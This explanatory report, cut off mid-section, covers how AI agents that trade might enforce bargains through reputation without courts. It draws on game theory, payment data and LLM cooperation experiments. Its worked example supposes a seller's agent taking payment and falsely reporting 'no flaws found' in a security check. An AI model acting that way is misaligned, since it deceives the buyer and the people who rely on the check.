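# Private ordering and reputation among AI agents without state enforcement

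## What private ordering is and what problem it solves

Private ordering means rules and sanctions that trading parties make and apply themselves, without relying on the state to enforce them. Merchants have often used such rules where courts were distant or slow. A trader who cheated lost future business, was shunned by other merchants, or had to answer to a judge chosen from the trade. Some AI agents now trade too, paying other programs for data, computing power and small pieces of work. An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal and can act and transact for someone. Could these agents use private ordering to enforce their bargains with one another?

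A private order can enforce its rules effectively and still benefit its members while harming outsiders. A refusal to deal works as well against a seller who undercuts a price-fixing ring as against one who steals.

### A trade between two agents

Suppose a small firm's AI agent has written code for the firm's website and needs a security check before the site goes live. A stranger's agent offers to do the check for six cents, payable in advance. The check is worth ten cents to the firm and costs the seller two cents in computing. Once paid, the seller's agent can run the check, or it can report "no flaws found" without looking.

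The table gives each side's gain in cents, the buyer's first.

| | Seller's agent runs the check | Seller's agent keeps the money and does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent pays** | 4, 4 | −6, 6 |
| **Buyer's agent does not pay** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

An honest trade leaves both sides four cents better off. But once the buyer has paid, the seller's agent gains four cents if it does the work and six if it doesn't, so it does better by not working unless the choice has other consequences. A buyer's agent that foresees this won't pay, because it would lose six cents. No equilibrium of this game (a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone) therefore includes a payment, and the two sides miss out on the eight cents they could have made between them.

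In general, suppose the check is worth v to the buyer, its price is p, and it costs the seller c to perform. If the buyer's agent puts the chance of honest delivery at q, its expected gain is qv − p, so it should pay only when q is greater than p/v, which is 60% in this example. The seller gains p − c by delivering and p by cheating, so cheating earns it an extra c, the two cents it saves by not doing the work. A lower price reduces the chance of honest delivery the buyer needs, but doesn't change the seller's gain from cheating. Any consequence of cheating that costs the seller more than two cents would be enough to deter it.

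If the seller delivers first instead, the buyer is tempted to take the finished check and keep its six cents. This happens in practice. In problem reports from software projects that combine AI agents with cryptocurrency payments, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found programs that ran a paid service, or kept the finished work available, although the payment had never gone through. The usual fix was to block delivery until the money had arrived. That protects the seller, but the buyer must again pay before receiving the work, as in the top row of the table.

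### Four sources of honesty

The seller's agent might deliver even when failing to would save it two cents, because its developer trained it to keep promises or its instructions require it to. Such honesty needs no enforcement. But a stranger cannot see the training or the instructions, and whoever runs the agent can change the instructions at any time.

The partner can also retaliate. If the website agent needs a check every day, it can switch to another seller after one bad report, and the first seller loses the four cents it would have earned on each later order. This is direct reciprocity, in which an agent treats a partner as that partner treated it.

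Other traders may also respond if they learn what happened. The seller then has a reputation, meaning that what others believe about its past conduct affects how they deal with it. In the mild case, some demand a lower price or payment on delivery. In the severe case, called exclusion, many refuse to deal with the seller at all, including traders it never harmed.

Finally, a court can order the seller's owner to pay, and the state can seize property if the owner does not.

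Private ordering includes a trading partner's retaliation, the response of other traders, and rulings by a private judge whom the parties have agreed to obey. Several groups have begun to design arbitration for agents. A private judge has no officers to enforce a ruling, so unless the judge holds a deposit or can call on a state court, the ruling is effective only to the extent that the losing side fears how other traders will respond if it disobeys.

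A platform owner's rule can look like private ordering but works differently. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports Mastercard's position that only registered agents can transact on its network. Mastercard sets that condition and can exclude whoever fails it, while the traders neither wrote the rule nor apply it. The distinction is less clear when a platform publishes ratings and leaves customers to act on them, because the owner supplies the information but the traders still impose the sanction.

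The other is code that removes the opportunity to cheat. In automatic escrow, the familiar example, a program holds the buyer's money and releases it when some condition is met. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes payment both with and without escrow. In a direct payment, the money reaches the agent's wallet at once, as in the six-cent trade. Under the Agent Commerce Protocol, a scheme for hiring agents, the client's money goes into a common escrow, and an evaluator may look at the work before the job closes. *A402* (2026) goes further and proposes a payment system that ties the transfer of money to the execution of the service.

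Where such code works, nobody needs a reputation for that part of the bargain, but how far it works depends on what a program can check. A program can confirm that a report arrived, and perhaps that a certain piece of software ran, but it can't easily confirm that the report is any good. An empty report of "no flaws found" would pass many automatic tests. If an evaluator has to judge quality, the parties are relying on a private judge again and need some reason to trust the evaluator.

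### What an AI agent consists of, and who answers for it

The "seller's agent" that the table treats as a single trader is a system of several parts built around a model that produces text. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) explains that an agent differs from the model alone because it can take an open-ended goal, plan how to achieve it, and carry out the plan with outside tools such as search engines and spreadsheets, under only limited human oversight. The agent's behaviour depends on the combination of its model, instructions, tools and any memory it keeps between tasks, which this report calls its configuration.

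An agent that trades also needs a wallet to pay from and an identity that others can recognise. Neither is part of its configuration, and the two need not be linked. Jin and colleagues point out that one party can create and hold an agent's entry in a public registry while the agent does business through a separate wallet, so it is not obvious what a bad record should attach to.

An agent's operator is the person or firm that deploys it and could be made to answer for it. Birch writes that agents legally have no money, rights or liabilities, so some real person or company always pays. In the example, the firm with the website is one operator and the stranger is the other. An operator may run one agent or thousands. Being poor doesn't harm a piece of software, so the threat of lost business can work only if it reaches the operator or changes what the agent does.

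### Where courts are weak, and where they are not

The most obvious obstacle to suing over a six-cent security check is that filing the claim would cost many times more than the loss. Card payments are also impractical at this size. Jin and colleagues cite a standard American card-processing charge of 2.9% plus 30 cents, and the 30 cents alone is five times the price of the security check. This is one reason agents pay each other in stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar and transferred over a blockchain, a shared public ledger. But an agent that pays in stablecoins can't dispute a charge and have it reversed, as a cardholder can, and ordinarily gets its money back only if the recipient returns it.

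Speed makes the problem worse. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) notes that the agent signs a payment and an intermediary broadcasts it without human review, which leaves no point at which to hold the payment or ask for confirmation. The payments are also too small to trigger alerts for large amounts, and so numerous that they overwhelm alerts based on transaction counts. Kolt argues more broadly that monitoring and enforcement, the standard remedies for an unfaithful human representative, might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

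A buyer may also not know whom to sue, or where. The two operators may live in different countries and know only each other's wallet addresses. Public registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but Hodge reports that these declarations are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants do not make one. If the buyer does find the operator, the operator might claim that the agent exceeded its instructions and that no one agreed to the deal.

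The six-cent bargain is probably a binding contract in most of the United States. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* discusses the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted. The Act defines an "electronic agent" broadly enough to include a program that acts without any individual's review, and its section 14 indicates that two such programs can form a contract between their users even if no human reviews the deal. However, an individual can get out of a transaction if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, even the individual's own, which is a risk for honest sellers. Providers cannot disclaim that rule in their terms of service, which is partly why many shopping agents still ask for confirmation.

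The law still applies when agents trade, but a single loss is usually too small to be worth pursuing. That changes when the losses add up. A seller that took six cents from each of a million buyers would hold $60,000, enough to interest a prosecutor or a class-action lawyer who could find the operator. Private ordering is best suited to losses below that level, or to cases where the operator is out of reach.

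### How much agents traded in 2026

The term "agentic commerce" covers two kinds of trade that raise different problems. In the first, an agent buys from a shop on a person's behalf. In the second, an agent pays for a service it needs to finish its own task, and the seller may be another agent.

AI agents' shopping on behalf of people grew very fast in 2026 from almost nothing. On the merchant network of the fraud-prevention firm Forter, agents placed 197 times as many orders between November 26 and 30 as in the 2025 peak season, according to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026). In the 2026 season, the average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that agents still placed only about one Black Friday order in 6,150, while far more shoppers used AI to choose what to buy. These buyers need private ordering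 least because the seller is generally a shop with a name and an address, the sums are large enough to justify a complaint, and consumer law applies.

The agent that buys a six-cent security check belongs to the other kind of trade, where large payment counts are misleading because most payments are tiny. The most visible channel for this trade is x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025 so that software could pay for web requests automatically. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, by the third quarter of 2026, over 87% of them for less than ten cents. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million payments on Base in a 30-day period ending around the start of August, worth $639,049 in total, or an average of about five and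 a half cents each.

In many x402 payments, people are paying themselves. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced the source and destination of the money in 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. About 21% of the payments went from a wallet to itself or stayed inside a provably closed loop. Three wallets made about 27 million of these. Another 64% stayed within a cluster of wallets that shared a funder or had some other telling link. Ling and colleagues do not call all of the payments within clusters fake, because a company that holds wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern. They conclude only that independent trade over those nine months was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million.

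Hodge asked how much of the buying was done by agents at all, since an ordinary script leaves the same trace as an agent. Starting from $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025, Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten customers. That left $25.6 million, of which between 0.6% and 7.5% looked like the work of agents, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million. The test may well be too strict, as Hodge concedes, since an agent that buys the same service at the same price every day looks like a script. But even the upper figure is small, and it covers only whether the payer is an agent. The seller is often an ordinary web service with a price list, so trade in which one agent hires another is presumably smaller still.

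Who pays whom may matter more than how much they trade. Ling and colleagues found that the payments form separate stars, in which many wallets pay one central recipient and hardly anyone else. Honest billing for a web service could also produce this pattern. But the typical pair among the 40 largest recipients had no paying wallets in common, so a buyer cheated by one recipient would have found few of its other customers at the other recipients to warn.

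## Reputation: when the threat of losing future trade is enough

Suppose a buyer who paid six cents for a false security report warns the seller's other customers. The warning helps them even if the seller never changes. An agent built on a weak model may miss the same flaws in every check, and buyers who know its record can buy elsewhere. They are using its reputation to forecast quality, which is useful whenever past conduct resembles future conduct. Reputation is a sanction when the seller's agent could do the work and delivers because it expects to lose later orders over a false report. A sanction also requires somebody on the seller's side to look ahead, either the agent itself or an operator who will change its configuration to protect sales.

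On a real marketplace, one bad rating both protects other buyers and punishes the seller. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the game theory of large groups, uses eBay as an example. Buyers and sellers there may live thousands of miles apart and deal only once, and courts step in only for the worst misconduct. But a seller who cheats one buyer gets a bad rating that may drive away many others. Each buyer who stays away is mainly protecting its own money, but the seller still loses the sale.

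### From one partner's memory to everyone's knowledge

Direct reciprocity works without ratings. A seller that cheats the website agent earns six cents once and loses its daily orders, while an honest seller earns four cents on every order. Let δ, the continuation factor, be the chance that the buyer will need another check. Honest delivery is then worth 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + …, or 4/(1 − δ) cents. This is at least six cents whenever δ is at least one third, so even a fairly weak prospect of repeat business keeps this seller honest.

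But δ here refers to another order from the same buyer. It falls towards zero if the buyer needs only one check, or if the market is so large that the same two agents hardly ever meet again. Under indirect reciprocity, strangers punish the seller, because the next buyer treats the seller as the seller treated others. The seller therefore has to consider all the business it might do, not just one customer's return. Strangers can react only to what they know, so the spread of information is as important as repetition.

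### How likely the news has to be

The standard model is the donation game, in which a donor can give up c to provide a partner with a larger benefit b. The recipient makes no decision, and the donor gets nothing back from anyone in that round, so the donor can't use the recipient's record to predict its own return. The game therefore separates the use of reputation to sanction past behavior from its use to predict how a partner will behave.

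Let the roles alternate, so that this round's donor is next round's recipient, with a new partner each time. Donors help partners in good standing and refuse the rest. An agent that refuses a partner in good standing saves c now. With probability q, the next donor learns of the refusal and withholds b. The agent gives the next round a weight of δ, so its expected loss is δqb, and helping pays when

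δqb ≥ c, or equivalently δq ≥ c/b.

If helping costs 1 and is worth 4 to the recipient, c/b is 0.25. With δ = 0.8, q must be at least 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31, so news of a refusal has to reach roughly one donor in three. An agent that refuses saves 1 and loses an average of 0.64 if q = 0.2, or 1.6 if q = 0.5.

| Continuation factor δ | Smallest q at which helping pays (c = 1, b = 4) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
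| 0.9 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 |
| below 0.25 | none |

Whether helping is worthwhile depends only on the product of δ and q, so wider publicity (a higher q) can make up for a weaker prospect of future dealings (a lower δ). But if δ is below 0.25, helping isn't worthwhile even when everyone hears of every refusal.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, found the same ratio by analyzing which strategies natural selection would preserve. Cooperation can persist only if the probability of knowing a recipient's image, their word for reputation, exceeds the cost-to-benefit ratio of the act (q > c/b). This is the condition above with δ = 1, except that at exact equality a donor is indifferent.

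The numbers are less favourable for the security check. A seller that loses an order loses its own four-cent profit, not the ten cents the check is worth to the buyer. Cheating saves two cents, so δq must be at least one half to deter it. Suppose competition pushes the price down from six cents to three. The lower price makes a stranger worth trying, but it also cuts the seller's profit to one cent per order, so the threat of losing a single order can't outweigh the two cents saved by cheating. The seller would have to expect to lose several.

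Records can be wrong as well as missing. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, derive the condition for a population whose members all share the same opinion of each other. The amount by which helping raises the donor's chance of a good name, multiplied by the long-run value of a good name, must exceed c. Under the simpler successful rules, that value is b, and the increase in the chance of a good name takes the place of q. Suppose that 10% of intended help fails, 10% of refusals pass for help, and 10% of all verdicts are reversed. Helping then raises the chance of a good name by 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. The last factor is 0.8 because reversed verdicts give some helpers a bad name and some refusers a good one, which does twice the damage of the other errors. If c is 1, donors would still help when b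 is 4 but not when b is 1.5.

### What removes the threat

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the limits of the threat of losing future trade in four propositions about the donation game. The agents are self-interested, alternate between donor and recipient, and never meet the same partner twice, which rules out direct reciprocity.

A known last round destroys cooperation. If everyone knows that the game ends after round 10, nobody can punish a refusal in round 10, so every donor refuses. A donor in round 9 then has no use for a good record, because it will get nothing in round 10 whatever it does. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Zhu and colleagues prove that, even if everyone can see every act, universal refusal is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one whose threats the agents would want to carry out. An uncertain end does much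 less harm. A game with a one-in-five chance of stopping after each round has δ = 0.8. But an agent that its operator will retire on a known date is in the same position as the round-10 donor, unless the operator has its own reputation to protect.

Cooperation can unravel in a similar way when records expire. Wolitzky describes a result in which lenders see only the last T periods of a borrower's history. These lenders have no reason to turn away a borrower whose default is about to drop off the record, so the record effectively lasts T − 1 periods, then T − 2, and so on. Cooperation returns if lenders see only whether a default occurred in those T periods, and not when.

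If only the recipient sees what the donor did, q is zero and donors refuse to help even in an endless game. With a fully public record, Zhu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which everyone helps exists if δ is at least c/b. In their proof, all agents stop helping forever after the first refusal. This punishment requires the same minimum δ as the loss of a single benefit, because an agent that nobody will help again loses all its later benefits but also stops paying the costs of helping. Helping throughout is worth (δb − c)/(1 − δ²) to a donor, which is positive only if δb exceeds c. Above that threshold, the harsher punishment is a stronger deterrent. In the worked example, it leaves a donor that refuses about 6.1 worse off, compared with 2.2 when the donor loses one benefit and saves one cost.

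Gossip can replace the public record at the same threshold, if each recipient truthfully announces what the donor did. This is encouraging for agents that have no central register, but a recipient's later income doesn't depend on what it announces, so it has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. If reporting cost even a fraction of a cent, a self-interested recipient would keep quiet.

Universal refusal also remains an equilibrium, however public the record and however high δ is. If nobody rewards a good reputation, the first agent to help a stranger loses c and gains nothing. The condition δq ≥ c/b therefore determines when cooperation can last once agents expect it of each other, but it does not explain how they would come to expect it.

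### Punishment without names

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when its members know only their own experience, which seems to contradict the result on private observation. In Kandori's setting, members meet in random pairs, can't recognise each other, and choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. Everyone starts by cooperating, but anyone who meets a cheat stops cooperating with everybody. The cheat and its victim then cause two more members to stop cooperating, those four do the same to others, and eventually the original cheat meets members who no longer cooperate. A member patient enough to care about that will not cheat.

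This punishment, which economists call contagion, is slow in a large market. The number of defectors at first roughly doubles each round, so defection takes about ten rounds to reach most of a thousand traders and about twenty to reach most of a million. At δ = 0.8, a loss ten rounds away counts for about a tenth of a loss today, and one twenty rounds away for about a hundredth. Zhu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they assume that other agents react only to public information. They also assume that no pair ever meets twice, which in an endless game requires an unlimited supply of partners. In a population that large, defection would practically never spread back to the cheat.

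Contagion also harms people who did nothing wrong, and in its simplest form a single mistake triggers it. Wolitzky describes a fix by the economist Glenn Ellison, in which a shared random signal occasionally prompts everyone to start cooperating again. This works when mistakes are rare, but not when some members always cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, prove that if some members never cooperate, cooperation becomes impossible in large anonymous groups. This is because nobody can tell a group with, say, fifty permanent cheats from one with fifty-one, so a self-interested member can join the cheats with almost no effect on how the rest behave. An open market for AI agents would almost certainly contain some programs that never deliver, whether by design or because of a bug, so this seems to me a decisive objection to relying on contagion there.

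Recognising partners doesn't help much if each pair rarely meets. An agent observes one partner per round, so keeping track of N agents takes about N rounds, which makes any punishment too far off to deter cheating. Wolitzky explains that gossip solves this problem because partners tell each other what they know about everyone else, and so pass on more information as the group grows.

Kandori's other result concerns communities where each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes by a fixed procedure. Such a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if its members are patient enough. In Kandori's construction, an offender's label shows the number of rounds of punishment remaining. Partners withhold cooperation only from the offender, so a mistake doesn't spread, and the offender can return once the number reaches zero. Kandori takes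 the labelling for granted, but AI agents would need somebody to keep the labels and some way to stop a cheat from escaping a bad one by taking a new name.

### Judging an agent that refuses a cheat

Whoever keeps the labels needs an assessment rule to determine which acts earn a good or bad reputation. The simplest is image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund studied. Under this rule, helping is good and refusing is bad, whoever the partner is.

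Suppose agent X has cheated and has a bad reputation. The next donor to meet X is agent Y, which has a good reputation. Under image scoring, Y gets a bad reputation if it refuses to help X. With the numbers of the worked example and a fully public record, refusing saves Y 1 but loses it 3.2 in the next round, so Y helps X. Other donors reason the same way, and X goes unpunished. This is second-order free riding, in which everyone gains if somebody punishes cheats, but each agent would rather leave the punishing to others. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls the dilemma image scoring's "Achilles heel".

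The strategy that Zhu and colleagues use to prove their gossip result has the same weakness. Recipients report only whether the donor helped, and donors permanently refuse anyone reported for refusing. If Y refused X, X could therefore ruin Y's reputation by truthfully reporting the refusal. Y would do better to help, so the threat against X isn't credible in that form. The threat becomes credible again, at the same threshold, if agents also consider whom the donor refused and let offenders recover by helping partners in good standing.

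In the donation game, a cleverer rule based on acts alone can solve the problem only if it sets the reward for helping at exactly c. The reward is the same whoever the partner is, so donors would refuse honest partners if it were lower and help cheats too if it were higher. Glynatsi and colleagues describe a rule that meets this condition by excusing some refusals at random. With c = 1, b = 4 and no errors, three-quarters of refusals would leave the donor's good name intact. Donors are then indifferent between helping and refusing, so nothing stops them from drifting into some other habit.

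Other rules take the recipient's reputation into account. Under all four rules in the table, helping a partner in good standing is good and refusing one is bad. The rules differ only in how they judge Y's treatment of X. The last column gives the level of cooperation calculated in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) for a population of 100 with public reputations, a benefit five times the cost, and error rates of 1%.

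| Assessment rule | Y refuses the cheat | Y helps the cheat | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | bad | good | 0.51 |
| Simple standing | good | good | 0.75 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 0.24 |
| Stern judging | good | bad | 0.96 |

Shunning does worst because Y gets a bad name just for meeting a cheat, whatever it does, and the next donor to meet Y has the same problem. Simple standing lets Y help or refuse X without harming its name, while stern judging requires Y to refuse. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found in *Stern-Judging* that stern judging emerged from a simulation of natural selection among groups. They attribute its success to its clarity, since punishment is certain and forgiveness is quick.

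Simple standing and stern judging both belong to the "leading eight", rules that keep cooperation stable and nearly complete whenever b exceeds c and errors are rare. Under all eight, Y can refuse X and stay in good standing, and X can regain good standing by helping someone who has it. Glynatsi and colleagues found that simple standing and stern judging tolerate the same amount of error, although agents that depart from stern judging lose more on average.

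The choice between those two matters more in trade than in the donation game. A donor saves money by refusing a cheat, so it will refuse if the rule permits it. A seller that turns away a buyer with a bad record may give up four cents of profit, especially if the buyer offers to pay in advance, so permission alone won't persuade it to refuse. Under stern judging, serving the cheat would damage the seller's own reputation, which could cost it more than the lost sale.

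However, stern judging depends heavily on agreement about who is bad. If Y refuses X because it believes X cheated, an observer who still thinks well of X will give Y a bad name, and a third agent may then disagree with both. When Pires and colleagues let individuals keep private opinions, cooperation fell almost to zero under a rule close to stern judging but held up moderately well under one close to image scoring. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky raise a related objection in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records*, which is that rules based on standing require too much information. To judge Y, an observer has to know X's reputation, which depended on the reputation of whomever X refused.

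In the donation game, cheating an honest partner and punishing a cheat are the same act, a refusal. Trade can separate them, because a buyer can punish a seller by declining to place an order, which is visibly different from taking the money and delivering nothing. Wolitzky reports that when agents can punish by walking away, a record of each agent's own acts is enough to support cooperation, because no agent wants to walk away from a partner it expects to be honest. A register of AI agents could then list undelivered and unpaid orders and omit declined orders and partners' histories. It would still need context to distinguish a seller that kept a payment as punishment for an earlier offence from one that cheated.

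### Groups with one bad member

Avoiding one partner is harder when several agents share a project, such as when three split the cost of a data set that all can use. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of three in which each member may pay 1 into a pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor R and split equally among all three, whether or not they paid, so a member can't contribute without also benefiting any cheat in the group.

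Wei and colleagues looked for combinations of assessment rule and strategy that sustain cooperation and that no other strategy can invade. With R = 2 and error rates of 2%, they found 656. At R = 1.1, where the group gains little from cooperating, 128 remained, and all of them fit the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". An agent contributes if both other members are in good standing. If it is in good standing itself and exactly one of the others is not, it doesn't contribute. This also hurts the innocent third member, but otherwise rare cheats could exploit groups of honest agents. What an agent does when both others are bad matters much less, because that seldom happens in a mostly cooperative population.

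Groups are also more fragile than pairs. In the pairwise game, the share of agents in good standing settles at the same level wherever it starts. In the group game, 12 of the 128 combinations have two possible levels, one with most agents in good standing and one with almost none. A population that falls below the tipping point between them slides to the lower level. The two levels occur where agents in bad standing have little or no chance to recover once good partners become scarce. The lower level disappeared when wrongly assigned bad standing was not much more common than wrongly assigned good standing.

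## Whether language-model agents act on each other's records

A bad record harms an agent only if other agents read it and treat the agent worse, and it deters only agents that foresee this treatment. Game theorists assume that agents act on records and expect others to do the same, but whether a language model does either depends on its training and instructions. Experimenters can test this by having models play games with known payoffs and changing what each player learns about the others.

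The broadest comparison of this kind comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons at length before it answers and one that answers directly. The prompts told every model to maximise its own points, and they gave the moves neutral labels in place of "cooperate" and "defect". Over more than 50,000 decisions, the six played four games:

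- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 2, so this is a donation game that runs in both directions at once.
- In the public goods game, each of three players can put 1 point into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both earn the lower price, plus 2 points for the cheaper seller and minus 2 for the dearer one, so each wants to undercut the other by one step.
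- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a partner decides whether to share the proceeds. Of the four, this is the most like paying a stranger's agent in advance for a security check.

### Cooperation when nothing rewards it

In a single round with no way to reward or punish, the newer models nearly always defected. The average score was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated about half the time, but it still kept its point in about 80% of public goods games.

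Some earlier evidence suggested that stronger reasoning makes models less cooperative. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a 2025 public goods experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues, in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated far less than some conventional models. Tewolde and colleagues found no such divide. Gemini 3 Flash defected whether or not it reasoned first, and Qwen3-30B, which isn't a reasoning model, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers train all modern models on text written by reasoning models.

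Zhu and colleagues also saw ordinary chat models refuse to help in their donation game without gossip, where refusing is the only equilibrium. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 36%. The researchers conclude that reasoning models follow incentives more closely than chat models and are not inherently less cooperative. Reasoning models refuse when helping cannot bring a reward and help when a good reputation benefits them, whereas chat models sometimes help even when they gain nothing from it.

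That explanation also fits the low scores in CoopEval. A model told to collect points should defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, because defecting earns it one more point whatever the other player does. Stronger reasoning therefore needn't undermine private ordering, which has to work among self-interested traders anyway. But it does remove the tendency to cooperate with strangers that GPT-4o showed, so cooperation depends more on reputation.

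### Repeat partners, records and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues then gave the models reasons to cooperate. In the repeated versions of the games, they told the models that there was an 80% chance of another round after each one (δ = 0.8), and showed them the results of the last three rounds. Every game actually ran for 15 rounds, and later rounds counted for less in the score.

Some players kept the same partner throughout. Others met a random partner each round and saw that partner's recent games. In a third version, players also saw the recent games of their partner's earlier partners, and of those partners' partners.

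Two other mechanisms, contracts and mediators, applied to a single round. Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on their moves. For instance, if a defector in the prisoner's dilemma must pay the other player 2 points, defecting loses a point instead of gaining one. A mediator is a program that moves for everyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all players can read beforehand. A good plan is to cooperate if everyone has delegated and to defect otherwise, so that nobody gains by staying out. The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

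The table puts the average payoffs from each game on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Same partner | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Longer chain of records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
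| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts and mediators did best, but both depend on enforcement, so their results are not evidence that agents can keep order without it. The game software transferred the points, and an agent that had signed could not withhold them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between similar models, describes contracting as the use of "enforceable commitments or transfers". The software could also identify exactly who had defected, which an escrow program often can't do. The score of 0.80 shows that models can draft and accept good bargains when those bargains are enforced. Enforcement need not come from a court, but the traders would have to trust whoever provided it.

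Keeping the same partner requires no enforcer, so the 0.59 score is the best evidence in CoopEval that models can sustain cooperation by themselves. However, it is evidence for direct reciprocity, which does not help a buyer who needs a single check from a stranger.

The trust game gave an encouraging result for strangers, with records alone securing two-thirds of the possible gain. The traveller's dilemma lowers the average, but cooperation in that game means that two sellers keep their prices up, so less of it might well be good for customers. Even without that game, the average for partners' records rises only to 0.41, compared with 0.66 for a repeat partner.

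### Why records helped so little

The weak result for records is puzzling because the agents had an incentive to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defection saves 1 point and then stays visible for three rounds. If every partner who saw it withheld cooperation, the defector would lose 2 points in each of those rounds. Discounted to the time of the defection, those losses total 2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51), or about 3.9 points. Cooperating would still be the better choice even if a visible defection lowered the chance of a partner's cooperation by only 26 percentage points.

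Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a high enough δ, each mechanism can support any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. For reputation, the full proof requires an unlimited history and the longer chain of records. With only three rounds visible, they prove only that an equilibrium exists, and agents might not want to carry out its threats when the time comes. Universal defection is also an equilibrium. But neither point explains the gap between records and repeat partners, because both apply equally when the partner stays the same.

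The models reacted to bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time when a partner had defected in the previous round. But they did not reward good records. Under reputation, they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. An agent has little reason to keep its record clean if a clean record earns no better treatment than a blank one.

That comparison is flawed because partners lack a history only in the first round. The difference could arise because cooperation declined as the game went on, regardless of what any particular record contained. A model that has met several defectors may cooperate less with everyone.

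Defections in the first round may have done much to undermine cooperation. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two Geminis kept their point or undercut 50% to 100% of the time. Many players then had a defection on record, and partners who punished them by defecting got one too. A short record of this kind doesn't distinguish well between an agent that cheats and one that defects to avoid being cheated.

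The average fell from 0.32 to 0.23 with the longer chain, even though that chain contained some of the context that assessment rules such as stern judging require. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that either the extra information or its layout in the prompt did more harm than good. The prompt showed the information as a log of games nested inside other games, and a simpler summary might work better.

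The models also responded to δ in the wrong direction. An agent that weighed the value of its future reputation would cooperate more as another round became more likely. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma with simple records, the score instead fell from 0.54 at δ = 0.7 to 0.41 at 0.8 and 0.32 at 0.9. With the longer chain, the scores were less regular (0.47, 0.36 and 0.41) but also did not rise overall. Each setting had only three runs.

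The models' written reasoning points to doubt about the other players. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort that reasoning into 15 categories. Under reputation, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, a uniquely high rate. Reciprocity (answering good treatment with good and bad with bad) appeared occasionally when models played a repeat partner, but not under reputation. A written explanation doesn't always reflect what produced the choice, so this is weaker evidence than the moves themselves.

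*In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that the outcomes of such games follow largely from the payoffs the experimenter sets. That is true of the single-round games and mostly true of the games with repeat partners. In the reputation games, the payoffs favoured cooperation about as strongly as in the repeat-partner games, but the models cooperated much less.

### Would competition weed out the defectors?

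Operators can replace an agent that earns too little, so a market might become more cooperative even if many of its first agents are uncooperative. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard calculation from evolutionary game theory. Each model starts with a sixth of the market. At each of 1,000 steps, the calculation multiplies each model's share by e^(0.1 × its average payoff) and rescales the shares to add up to one. If one model earns one point more than another, its share grows by about 10% relative to the other's at each step.

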